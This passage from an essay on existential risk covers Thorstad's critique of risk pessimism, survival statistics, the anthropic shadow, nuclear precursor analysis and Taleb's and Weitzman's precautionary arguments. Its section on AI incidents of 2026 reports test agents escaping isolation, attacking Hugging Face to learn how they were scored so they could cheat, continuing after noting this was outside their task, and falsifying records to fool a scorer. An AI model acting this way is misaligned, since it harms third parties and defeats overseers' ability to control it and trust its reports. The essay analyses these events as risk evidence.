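This is the earlier recursion for a good year, except that a century now counts only if humanity survives it. Solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is

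f·r × v/r = f·v.

The r cancels because a higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the future being saved in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth the same whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Removing all of this century's risk adds only v, which at 20 percent raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v.

Thorstad shows that comparing equal cuts in percentage points is worse for the pessimist than comparing a cut from 20 percent to 10 with a cut from 2 percent to 1, though it may seem fairer because the cut from 20 percent is probably harder. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v if the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v if it is 2 percent.

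A century of human existence is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce risk may be justified by their benefits to living people alone. He disputes the further claim that even tiny reductions in risk outweigh everything else because of the vast number of people not yet born. On his assumptions, removing a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

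### Richer futures and longer protection

The assumption that every century has the same value is the easiest to attack, because later centuries may have more people leading better lives. Thorstad lets the value grow. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a constant risk of 20 percent per century and 50v at 0.2 percent. If the value grows with the square of N, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. If it grows with the cube, as might happen if people settled space in every direction at once, they are 60.5v and about 75 million v. Growth raises the value of preventing ruin at both levels of risk, but far more at the lower one.

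Longer-lasting protection also adds little value on the pessimist's view. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries adds 10v. If the risk is 20 percent per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth adds five-ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45v.

A sudden jump in value is a more serious problem for Thorstad. If every century after this one were worth 1,000v, removing all of this century's risk would add about 800v, even if the risk stayed at 20 percent for ever. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's version of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a civilization using much of the sun's energy could make a century worth over a billion times as much as this one. He suggested modelling a value that rises quickly and then levels off. Thorstad answered that he had not considered this kind of growth and would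 like to see it modelled. He added that even a vastly more valuable future counts for little if humanity is unlikely enough to reach it. That is true, but at 20 percent a century humanity is quite likely to reach the next century or two.

### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best response is the time of perils hypothesis, which he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now because of new technology, but will drop to a low level if humanity survives long enough to learn to manage its inventions.

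Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in each later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, which is v for this century plus 999v for the future. An 80 percent chance of surviving is worth 800v, so removing this century's risk adds 200v. If the risk were 20 percent in every century, removing this century's risk would add only v.

The answer changes if the dangerous period lasts longer. The table gives the value of removing all of this century's risk, calculated with Thorstad's formula and assuming a 20 percent risk in each century of the dangerous period.

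| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20v | 16v | 8.8v | 3.6v | 1.3v | 1.0v |
| 0.1% | 200v | 160v | 83v | 28v | 3.9v | 1.0v |
| 0.01% | 2,000v | 1,600v | 820v | 269v | 30v | 1.0v |

Preventing one catastrophe has very high value only if the period of peril is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive that period. The first should spend a lot on surviving Saturday. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does on the first day, so he should make the most of the time he has.

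If a superintelligence is dangerous only at launch, the first column applies. If it instead had to avoid a fatal mistake in every later decade, as Yampolskiy fears, the value of a safe launch would be closer to the value under constant risk.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad objects that they give few details of how this would happen or how far it would lower the risk. They might mean that nations will learn to act together. But a government that already acts for 5 percent of the world's population would act for at most twenty times as many people if all nations united, and the increase would be even smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15 percent. Thorstad thinks this gain is far smaller than the pessimist needs.

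Wealth might also reduce the risk. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that spends optimally puts more and more of its money into safety. Under some conditions, the risk may climb for centuries but then falls exponentially, so its sum over all time is finite and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three doubts. Pessimists mostly fear new technology, not consumption. Safety research can create new dangers. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer them towards it. And governments tend to underspend on safety because each country benefits from the others' spending.

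Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two worlds in quick succession. Ord, however, estimates the next century's risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 and its total risk at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists," and thinks terrorists who could kill everybody on Earth with a virus could probably send it to Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but he expects none for many millennia. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks nobody can be so sure about technology even a few centuries from now. The table partly supports both sides. If settlement took ten centuries and cut the risk to 0.01 percent, removing this century's risk would still be worth 269v, but if settlement took fifty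 centuries, removing it would be worth no more than under constant risk.

Separate settlements, like Eubanks's hard drives, protect only against disasters that strike them one at a time. If a single person or machine can destroy them all, every new settlement adds people or machines that might do it.

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Matthew Rendall argues that a superintelligence with good aims and a permanent advantage over all rivals might neutralize the other threats. He also counts AI as a transition risk and says that treating it as a state risk exaggerates the danger. Superintelligence may also turn out to be impossible, in which case humanity was never exposed to it. Rendall gives a 5 to 10 percent chance, which he says is only his subjective judgment, that AI, space settlement or some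 unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

The protection would have to come from a system that people had reason to trust with permanent control, and a permanent advantage would make any mistake in its aims permanent too. The hope therefore assumes that people succeed in building a trustworthy system, which is the task that worries them about AI. Still, someone who thinks the launch has an even chance of ending in extinction can consistently expect the survivors to be very safe.

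### How likely a safe future has to be

Thorstad calls the arguments for a short time of perils inconclusive. Yetter-Chappell replies that this does not defeat the case for preventing ruin, because even a 1 percent chance that a short time of perils is real could dominate the expected value. Suppose somebody gives a 99 percent chance to a constant risk of 20 percent per century and a 1 percent chance to a time of perils that ends this century. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 3v if the risk after that is 0.1 percent per century, and about 2,000v if it is one in a million.

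The time of perils hypothesis adds roughly its probability times 0.2/q to the expected value, where q is the later risk. Each tenfold fall in q raises this gain tenfold, unless the person also thinks the safer future is ten times less likely. The dispute is therefore about how fast the probability assigned to a safe future should fall as that future gets safer. If it falls more slowly than q, the expected value has no upper limit, and the calculation has the problems with infinite futures that Wilkinson describes.

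The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, sees no reason for belief to shrink in proportion. He is answering a companion paper, Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), but the point is the same. He supposes a 10 percent chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity, saved from one catastrophe, would reach it before another struck. Together these make preventing a catastrophe about 100 times less valuable than if survival guaranteed a safe future. But he cites an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 people. Even if that estimate has only a 0.01 percent chance of being right, the expected number is 10^48, so he thinks a factor of 100 hardly matters. He also argues that a civilization lasting only 10,000 years could still create enormous value, for example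 by running huge numbers of happy digital minds.

Thorstad replied in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, that an unlikely claim doesn't come to matter just because someone gives it a 1 percent chance. His example is a "time of carols," in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and he would give it a probability below 10^−100. The versions of the time of perils that make preventing a catastrophe hugely valuable claim that the risk is now 10 to 20 percent a century, that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will stay that low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad thinks all of this together might deserve a probability far below 1 percent, and that its defenders need to argue for any higher figure.

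Thorstad also warns that each appeal to a small probability lowers the expected value by some orders of magnitude, so nobody can make such an appeal a dozen times. Multiplying twelve probabilities of 1 percent gives 10^−24. That alone would not overturn a case that starts from 10^52 people, because it leaves an expected 10^28. It would matter to somebody who ignores very small probabilities, and Thorstad mentions a philosophical defence of ignoring those below 5 × 10^−16.

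The carols are a poor comparison, as David Mathers pointed out in the discussion of the post. Hardly anyone will ever want the time of carols, but most people want to avoid disasters, so they have a reason to reduce risk and keep it low. Yetter-Chappell is also right that an argument can be inconclusive and still justify a probability large enough to matter. Thorstad answered that he leaves readers to supply their own probabilities. The two sides disagree about how likely people who want lasting safety are to achieve it, and neither has offered much evidence on that question.

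Rendall raises a simpler uncertainty, about the size of a constant risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely, the chance of lasting 5,000 years is 31 percent, and nearly all of that chance comes from the lower rate. A steady risk at the average of the two rates would give only 6 percent. Removing a separate one-off risk of 1 percent would be worth an average of 55 years of existence under this uncertainty, compared with 18 years at the average rate. However, removing a fraction f of this century's total risk is worth f times v at either rate, so the uncertainty doesn't change its value.

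Suppose two people agree that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction this century and, for simplicity, that nothing else will. One expects a 20 percent risk in every later century, perhaps from engineered diseases, and the other expects 0.1 percent. If each century that humanity reaches is worth v, surviving this one is worth 5v to the first person, so removing the AI risk is worth 0.5v. For the second person, surviving is worth 1,000v and removing the AI risk is worth 100v. They could agree about everything to do with AI and still differ by a factor of 200 over how much future value is at stake in preventing the catastrophe. For the first person, permanently halving the later risks would be worth 4.5v, nine times as much as removing the AI risk.

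## What a record of survival shows about the risk

Humanity has never gone extinct, so in trying to settle their disagreement, these two people can only count the occasions when extinction could have happened and did not. This record limits how high the hazard can plausibly be, but the limit is loose if the record is short.

### The rule of three

By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n comparable trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its hazard p, the chance of it happening in each trial, is below about 3/n. The rule follows from a common statistical practice of excluding any hazard that would have given such a record less than a 5 percent chance. Setting that chance, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 parachutes in a row open, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, but showing with the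 same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 parachutes opening in a row.

NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986. By the rule of three, those 24 flights were compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5 percent.

The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. If we start by assuming that every hazard from 0 to 1 is equally likely, Laplace's formula gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that an event will happen on the next trial, or 1 in 26 after 24 clean flights. On the same assumption, the chance of getting through another n trials is only slightly above one half, however large n is.

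### A hazard that might be zero

Laplace's assumption gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero, but some feared events may be impossible. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent a year. A known hazard of 1 percent, the average of the two, would give a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. With the uncertain hazard the chance is 57 percent, because survival is certain if the hazard is 0 and has a 13 percent chance if it is 2 percent.

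Surviving a century is also evidence about the size of the hazard. Of the 57 percent chance of surviving that long, 50 points come from the case where the hazard is 0, so the probability of that case rises from 50 percent to 50/57, or 88 percent. The estimated hazard for the following year falls from 1 percent to 0.23 percent, and the estimated chance of eventual ruin falls from 50 percent to 12 percent. The actual hazard has not changed, so anyone who faced a 2 percent hazard before still does.

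The result depends on the starting weights. Somebody who gave a hazard of 0 a 1 percent chance would raise that chance to 7 percent after the same century. The record multiplies the odds by about 7.5 in both cases, but it provides no basis for choosing the starting odds.

### Trials that are not alike

These calculations assume that the hazard is about the same from one trial to the next. Challenger took off on a much colder morning than any earlier shuttle, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals that failed.

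AI developers change their systems all the time. A model that has handled a billion requests without a catastrophe is very unlikely to cause one on the next similar request, but its successor may be able to do things that it could not. If each generation of models counts as one trial, ten generations without a catastrophe show only that the hazard is below 26 percent per generation, at 95 percent confidence. (The rule of three gives 30 percent, but it is rough for so few trials.) Even this limit assumes that later generations are no more dangerous than earlier ones, which is disputed.

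*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the two cases and notes that the engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials either. It argues that people often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice.

### The anthropic shadow

Another worry about survival records is that nobody could have observed one in which their own ancestors died out. If an asteroid had wiped out humanity's ancestors, nobody would be here to record the impact. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore understates the risk of events that could have prevented observers from existing.

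Their simplest model has one kind of catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, with probability P in a given period. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Among histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If the probability of an eruption in a given period, P, is one half and the probability of surviving it, Q, is one tenth, survivors would find an eruption in one period out of eleven. The true rate is one in two, so they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly have killed everybody.

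The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this overlooks the evidence from survival itself. Survivors of a dangerous world do see unusually few eruptions, but a dangerous world is also unlikely to have survivors, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose somebody looks back over eleven periods, finds one eruption, and wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. Humanity would survive all eleven periods with a chance of 0.14 percent at the higher rate and 39 percent at the lower, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate. Together these give odds of about 72 to 1 for the lower rate, exactly the odds we would get for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses. Ćirković and colleagues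 correctly calculate what survivors would see if the rate were one in two, but it doesn't follow that survivors who see one eruption in eleven periods should believe that rate.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth and who studies the same geological records. She could have discovered that humanity had died out, so the shadow does not apply to her. Yet she and a human scientist have practically the same evidence about volcanoes and should reach the same estimate. The remaining disagreement is about how people should reason before knowing who they are, since a world with more people has more people one could be. Thomas thinks we should not wait for an answer to that question before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way, and I agree.

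*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years. If that record can be taken at face value and conditions have stayed roughly the same, the rule of three puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000 a year, or 0.15 percent a century. Ord's much lower estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century is consistent with this limit. The record can't be used to estimate the risk from engineered viruses or advanced AI, because they are too new.

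### When the estimate itself is wrong

Where there is no useful record, experts calculate the risk from theory and sometimes get very low probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster.

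Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Under the same assumptions, Mangano's estimate of 10^−40 would also become one in a million.

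A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also get important calculations wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

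Ord and colleagues also describe a flaw in the safety case for an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York. One influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a particle that would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. After the accelerator had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom reported that the argument was flawed because it ignored the anthropic shadow. By Thomas's reasoning, the argument was right to ignore the anthropic shadow and the correction was mistaken. Either way, competent physicists made a mistake in an argument about the destruction of the Earth.

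One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for it to be lower. The same reasoning lowers estimates extremely close to certainty but hardly changes those in the middle, so someone who puts the chance of AI causing extinction at 10 percent learns almost nothing from the formula. But a developer who claimed that a new system had a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe would need to show that the chance of a flaw in the argument was nearly as small.

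Independent arguments are the best protection, since all of them would have to fail. A later study of black holes at Geneva argued that they would decay at once, and that any that didn't should keep their electric charge. If they kept it, cosmic rays, the fast particles that strike the Earth and Moon from space, would already have made equally dangerous black holes, and the Earth and Moon have survived. If the black holes neither decayed nor kept their charge, the survival of very dense stars would still rule out fast-growing ones.

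### Counting near misses at nuclear reactors

Engineers can also learn about a disaster that has not happened by studying events that could have led to it, which nuclear safety specialists call precursors. In 1978 a committee reviewing an official study of reactor risk urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors. The NRC set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which damaged a reactor core.

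The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators must report certain failures to the NRC, and reviewers pick out those that might matter. Analysts then enter what broke into a computer model of that plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that would damage the core. The model gives the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

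| Event | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 1985: the main water supply to the steam generators failed and an operator's error cut off the emergency supply | 1 in 100 |
| Shearon Harris, 1991: emergency cooling pumps were impaired for a whole refuelling cycle | 1 in 170 |
| Catawba 2, 1996: the plant lost outside power with a backup generator unavailable | 1 in 500 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: inspectors found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, among other faults | 1 in 170 |

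The programme has identified seven significant precursors since June 1985, the last in 2002. Their probabilities of core damage add up to about 0.03, so there was roughly a 3 percent chance that one of these events would have caused it. Nobody could have estimated this risk from the absence of a meltdown, or from a simple count of failures, since most failures are harmless.

The numbers are only as accurate as the model of the plant, so Ord's point about flawed arguments applies to them too. But each new event also tests the model, and the NRC corrects it when a real failure happens in a way the model left out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites similar near-miss reporting in aviation and healthcare as a source of lessons for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

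### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, under reduced safeguards, in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

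In the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot," several safeguards failed in turn. OpenAI's agents got around the barriers between them, reached the internet and entered another company's servers. Some of them noted that the attack was probably outside their task and continued anyway. Human oversight was also slow. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw in late May that agents were exchanging messages and using the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after the main attack and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

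Other safeguards worked. OpenAI could still stop the tests and quarantine the main model once it understood what was happening, and it says that customer data was unaffected. OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Under the NRC's method, this would not make the event less serious, because the guardrails were not running on the tests in July and the NRC counts equipment that was out of service for testing or maintenance as unavailable. The claim does suggest that extending the same guardrails to research could lower the hazard.

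OpenAI's case was not the only one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. Because several leading developers failed to contain their models, it is harder to attribute the problem to one company's mistakes.

Nobody has estimated how likely any of these events was to end in an irrecoverable loss of control. The nearest attempt is in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), where Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave what she stressed was a personal view. She wrote that compared with the known cheating of six months earlier, when typically a single agent edited a test or found an answer file, the incident "feels like" more than half of the way to an AI takeover. Her comparison describes how far the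 agents got, whereas an estimate like the NRC's would give the chance that they would have gone the rest of the way. That chance depends on how reliably something would have stopped them.

Suppose there are ten such incidents a year. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in ruin, the yearly hazard is 0.01 percent. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is nearly 10 percent. The number of incidents is of little use without the chance that each ends in ruin, and engineers can't calculate that chance because they have no tested model of how an AI takeover would unfold. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and which training encouraged their behavior, which would be a start toward estimating it.

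Some of the evidence arrived early in this case, which counts against Taleb's general view that evidence of ruin always comes too late. OpenAI and other developers had a chance to act on it, and OpenAI paused some of its work. But Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. The agents were trying to tamper with the records of their actions to fool an automated scorer, and METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked. Agents that set out to deceive people could hide more. The rule of three depends on people noticing the event if it happens, so a year without reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety if the systems had become better at concealing them.

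## Taleb's precautionary rule and its use for AI

People have to decide whether to do something even when the record is too short to show how dangerous it is. Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events, proposed a rule for such decisions in 2014 with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady and the complexity researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. Under this rule, anyone who wants to do something that might cause global ruin must first show with near-certainty that it is safe, and opponents don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

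The best-known precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted in 1992, is milder than Taleb's. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues drop the condition about cost, but they apply their rule only to harm that could be both systemic and irreversible, such as the extinction of humans or of all life. They recommend ordinary risk management for other dangers.

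### From spreading harm to a burden of proof

Taleb and colleagues first distinguish harm that stays where it happens from harm that spreads. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not cause pedestrians elsewhere to die, so road deaths vary little from year to year and past figures predict them well. In a banking panic, each failure makes the next more likely. Before 2008, banks depended on one another so heavily that a shock to a few could reach them all, and the calm since the 1980s misled anyone who relied on the statistics. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can tell whether harm would spread by studying how the parts of a system are connected, without estimating probabilities. For example, a naval architect can see that a ship without bulkheads would flood from end to end if it hit a rock, without knowing when that might happen.

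They also argue that repeated exposure makes ruin certain, but this holds only if the exposures never stop and their hazards add up to infinity. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable."

Taleb and his colleagues measure a harm by how much it destroys and for how long. A drought that halves a harvest destroys half a year's food. Extinction is permanent, so they count its harm as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, and they conclude that no benefit can make up for it, because benefits are always finite.

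Taleb and his co-authors argue that evidence of an extinction risk would come too late to help. Drug trials and accident statistics reveal a danger after it has hurt somebody, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. A record without disasters also proves little, just as a revolver that failed to fire last time could still fire the next. (Near misses can give earlier warning, as they do for reactor engineers.) Taleb and his co-authors do trust nature's long record. Life has survived trillions of small variations over 3 billion years, so they treat nature's ordinary variations as practically harmless. A new technology has no such record, so they want its promoters to prove that it is safe.

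The rule becomes stricter as uncertainty grows. Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models is not a reason to do less about climate change. If the models are unreliable, the climate could turn out much better or much worse than predicted, and an unexpectedly mild climate in one possible future does not make up for an uninhabitable one in another.

### Why modified crops and not reactors

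Their main example is genetically modified crops. Modified plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the genes. These crops also cover enormous areas. In 2014 almost 90 percent of the corn and 94 percent of the soybeans grown in the United States were modified, and corn goes into so many processed foods that a mistake would reach almost everybody.

Taleb and colleagues reject the defense of genetically modified crops that farmers have always altered their crops. Traditional breeders make small changes in many places over many generations, so a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads. An engineer who moves a fish gene into a tomato skips this slow, local testing. Planting one variety everywhere increases the danger, as the potato famine of the 19th century showed. Taleb and colleagues also dismiss the argument that modified crops would prevent hunger.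 They blame hunger on bad policy and compare the argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

Taleb and colleagues judge nuclear power an ordinary risk, despite the fear it causes, as long as countries use it in small quantities. A meltdown can do terrible damage to a region, but the damage stays there and scientists have studied it extensively, so governments can weigh the costs and benefits. In large quantities, reactors might carry some unseen global risk, and the precautionary rule would then apply. They give no figure for "small." They also exempt vaccines, and antibiotics if their use stays limited. Taleb disclosed that the main association of American nuclear operators had paid him to lecture in 2011. The payment doesn't affect the argument, which depends on whether harm can spread, not on how bad a single accident would be.

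The weakest step in the case against genetically modified crops is the inference that spread leads to ruin. A gene could spread everywhere and do no harm, or do harm that farmers could limit by switching to other plants. Taleb and colleagues describe no sequence of events in which modified corn ends human life. They argue that nature is richer than any model of it, so the models may miss a danger. This is true, but it makes the probability of ruin unknown, and that probability could still be extremely small.

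### Whether ruin is infinitely bad

An extremely small probability matters only if the harm is enormous, and the argument of Taleb and colleagues requires infinite harm. But extinction can't take away more than the years that would otherwise have come. If the risk of extinction is a constant 0.1 percent a year, extinction would take away an expected 1,000 good years. The harm is infinite only if the expected value of the future has no limit, for example because the risk falls towards zero fast enough, or because the value of each year grows fast enough to outweigh the risk.

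They might reply that the risk from natural hazards is practically zero, so the future is endless unless people add new dangers. But even at a risk of one in a billion a year, the expected future is finite, at a billion years.

Their claim that benefits are always finite has a similar problem. If harm counts for as long as it lasts, so should a benefit. Eradicating a disease saves lives every year from then on, and if the future is endless, that benefit is infinite too, so comparing it with an infinite harm gives no answer.

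Taleb and colleagues also do not consistently treat ruin as infinitely bad. They write that where very large events are rare enough, more uncertainty might raise the probability of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which they call "not quite worrisome." If ruin were infinitely bad, both probabilities would give an infinite expected loss. In practice, then, they ignore the risk below some threshold probability, but they do not say what that threshold is or how to find it.

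If the harm is very large but finite, there is a threshold below which a risk is acceptable. Suppose extinction would destroy a billion good years. A risk of 10^−30 is then an expected loss of far less than a trillionth of a second, which is too small to worry about. A risk of one in a million is an expected loss of 1,000 years, which very few inventions could justify. Expected value therefore supports much of what the rule recommends without treating the harm as infinite, as long as people include the whole future in the loss.

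### Fat tails

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only where the exposure is systemic and the tails are fat. A distribution has a fat tail when very large events are common enough for one of them to outweigh all the others combined. Wealth is an example. If two people together own $10 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Body weight has a thin tail, so two people who together weigh 300 kilograms are probably both heavy.

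Suppose that disasters killing about 1,000 people strike once a year on average, disasters killing 2,000 once every two years, disasters killing 4,000 once every four years, and so on. Each doubling in size halves the frequency, so each size adds 1,000 deaths to the yearly average, and the total has no limit. The expected prize in the St. Petersburg game is infinite for the same reason. If each doubling instead cut the frequency to a quarter, the sizes would add 1,000, 500, 250 and so on, and the total would never exceed 2,000.

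A real disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, so the sum stops after 23 doublings, at about 8 billion deaths. The table gives the averages up to that limit.

| Disasters twice as large are | Average deaths a year | Average from sizes that strike at least once a century | Share of deaths from disasters that kill over a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter as frequent | 2,000 | 1,900 | 0.1% |
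| half as frequent | 24,000 | 7,000 | 58% |
| 71 percent as frequent | 9.9 million | 0.3 million | 99% |

Someone with a century of records would estimate the first average well, put the second at less than one-third of its true value, and miss almost all of the third average. The claim that evidence comes too late is partly right, because with a fat tail, most of the expected harm can lie in events that are absent from the data, even if every possible catastrophe is finite.

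Statisticians describe these patterns with an exponent, which is 2, 1 and 0.5 in the three rows. If losses have no upper limit, their average is finite only if the exponent is greater than 1.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (2009), argues that people should expect a fat tail whenever they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose scientists expect 3 degrees of warming, with possible outcomes following a bell curve. If they know that its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2 degrees, the chance of more than 9 degrees is 0.13 percent. If they think the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3 degrees, the chance is 1.1 percent. For more than 15 degrees, the chance rises from one in a billion to 1 in 63,000. Nearly all of this risk comes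 from the possibility that the spread is large, which limited data can never quite rule out because samples contain few extreme events.

Weitzman used 22 published studies to estimate roughly how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Allowing for gases that thawing soils and warming seas might release, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10 degrees of warming over about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20. He called these figures "unbelievably crude," but he thought people should worry more about disaster when its probability is less certain.

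He then asked how much people should be willing to give up today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future. An extra dollar matters more to the poor. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, it matters four times as much to somebody whose consumption has halved, sixteen times as much after two halvings, and 4^n times as much after n. In Weitzman's model, the chance of n halvings shrinks only as a power of n, such as 1/n^10. Because 4^n eventually outgrows any power of n, the amount people should be willing to give up is infinite, however many studies scientists carry out.

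To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that below some level of consumption civilization is in effect dead and things can get no worse. He derived this floor from the amount people would pay to reduce the chance of reaching it. If civilization is worth 100 times yearly consumption per person, which is roughly the value people place on their own lives, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is worth 1,000 times as much as yearly consumption, the floor is 0.1 percent. A 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the floor then adds about $10 to the value of a future dollar in the first case and about $1,000 in the second. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the value of a future dollar grows without limit as the assumed value of civilization grows. The answer is finite for any given value of civilization, but nobody knows that value.

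Weitzman called the theorem a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle," but it differs from Taleb's rule. Taleb and colleagues believe that cost-benefit analysis breaks down when ruin is possible. Weitzman reached his result with expected utility theory, the basis of cost-benefit analysis, and concluded that the analysis depends on how people value the worst outcome. He also put the burden of proof on economists who ignore the tail, rather than on everyone who proposes a risky activity.

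### Nordhaus's reply

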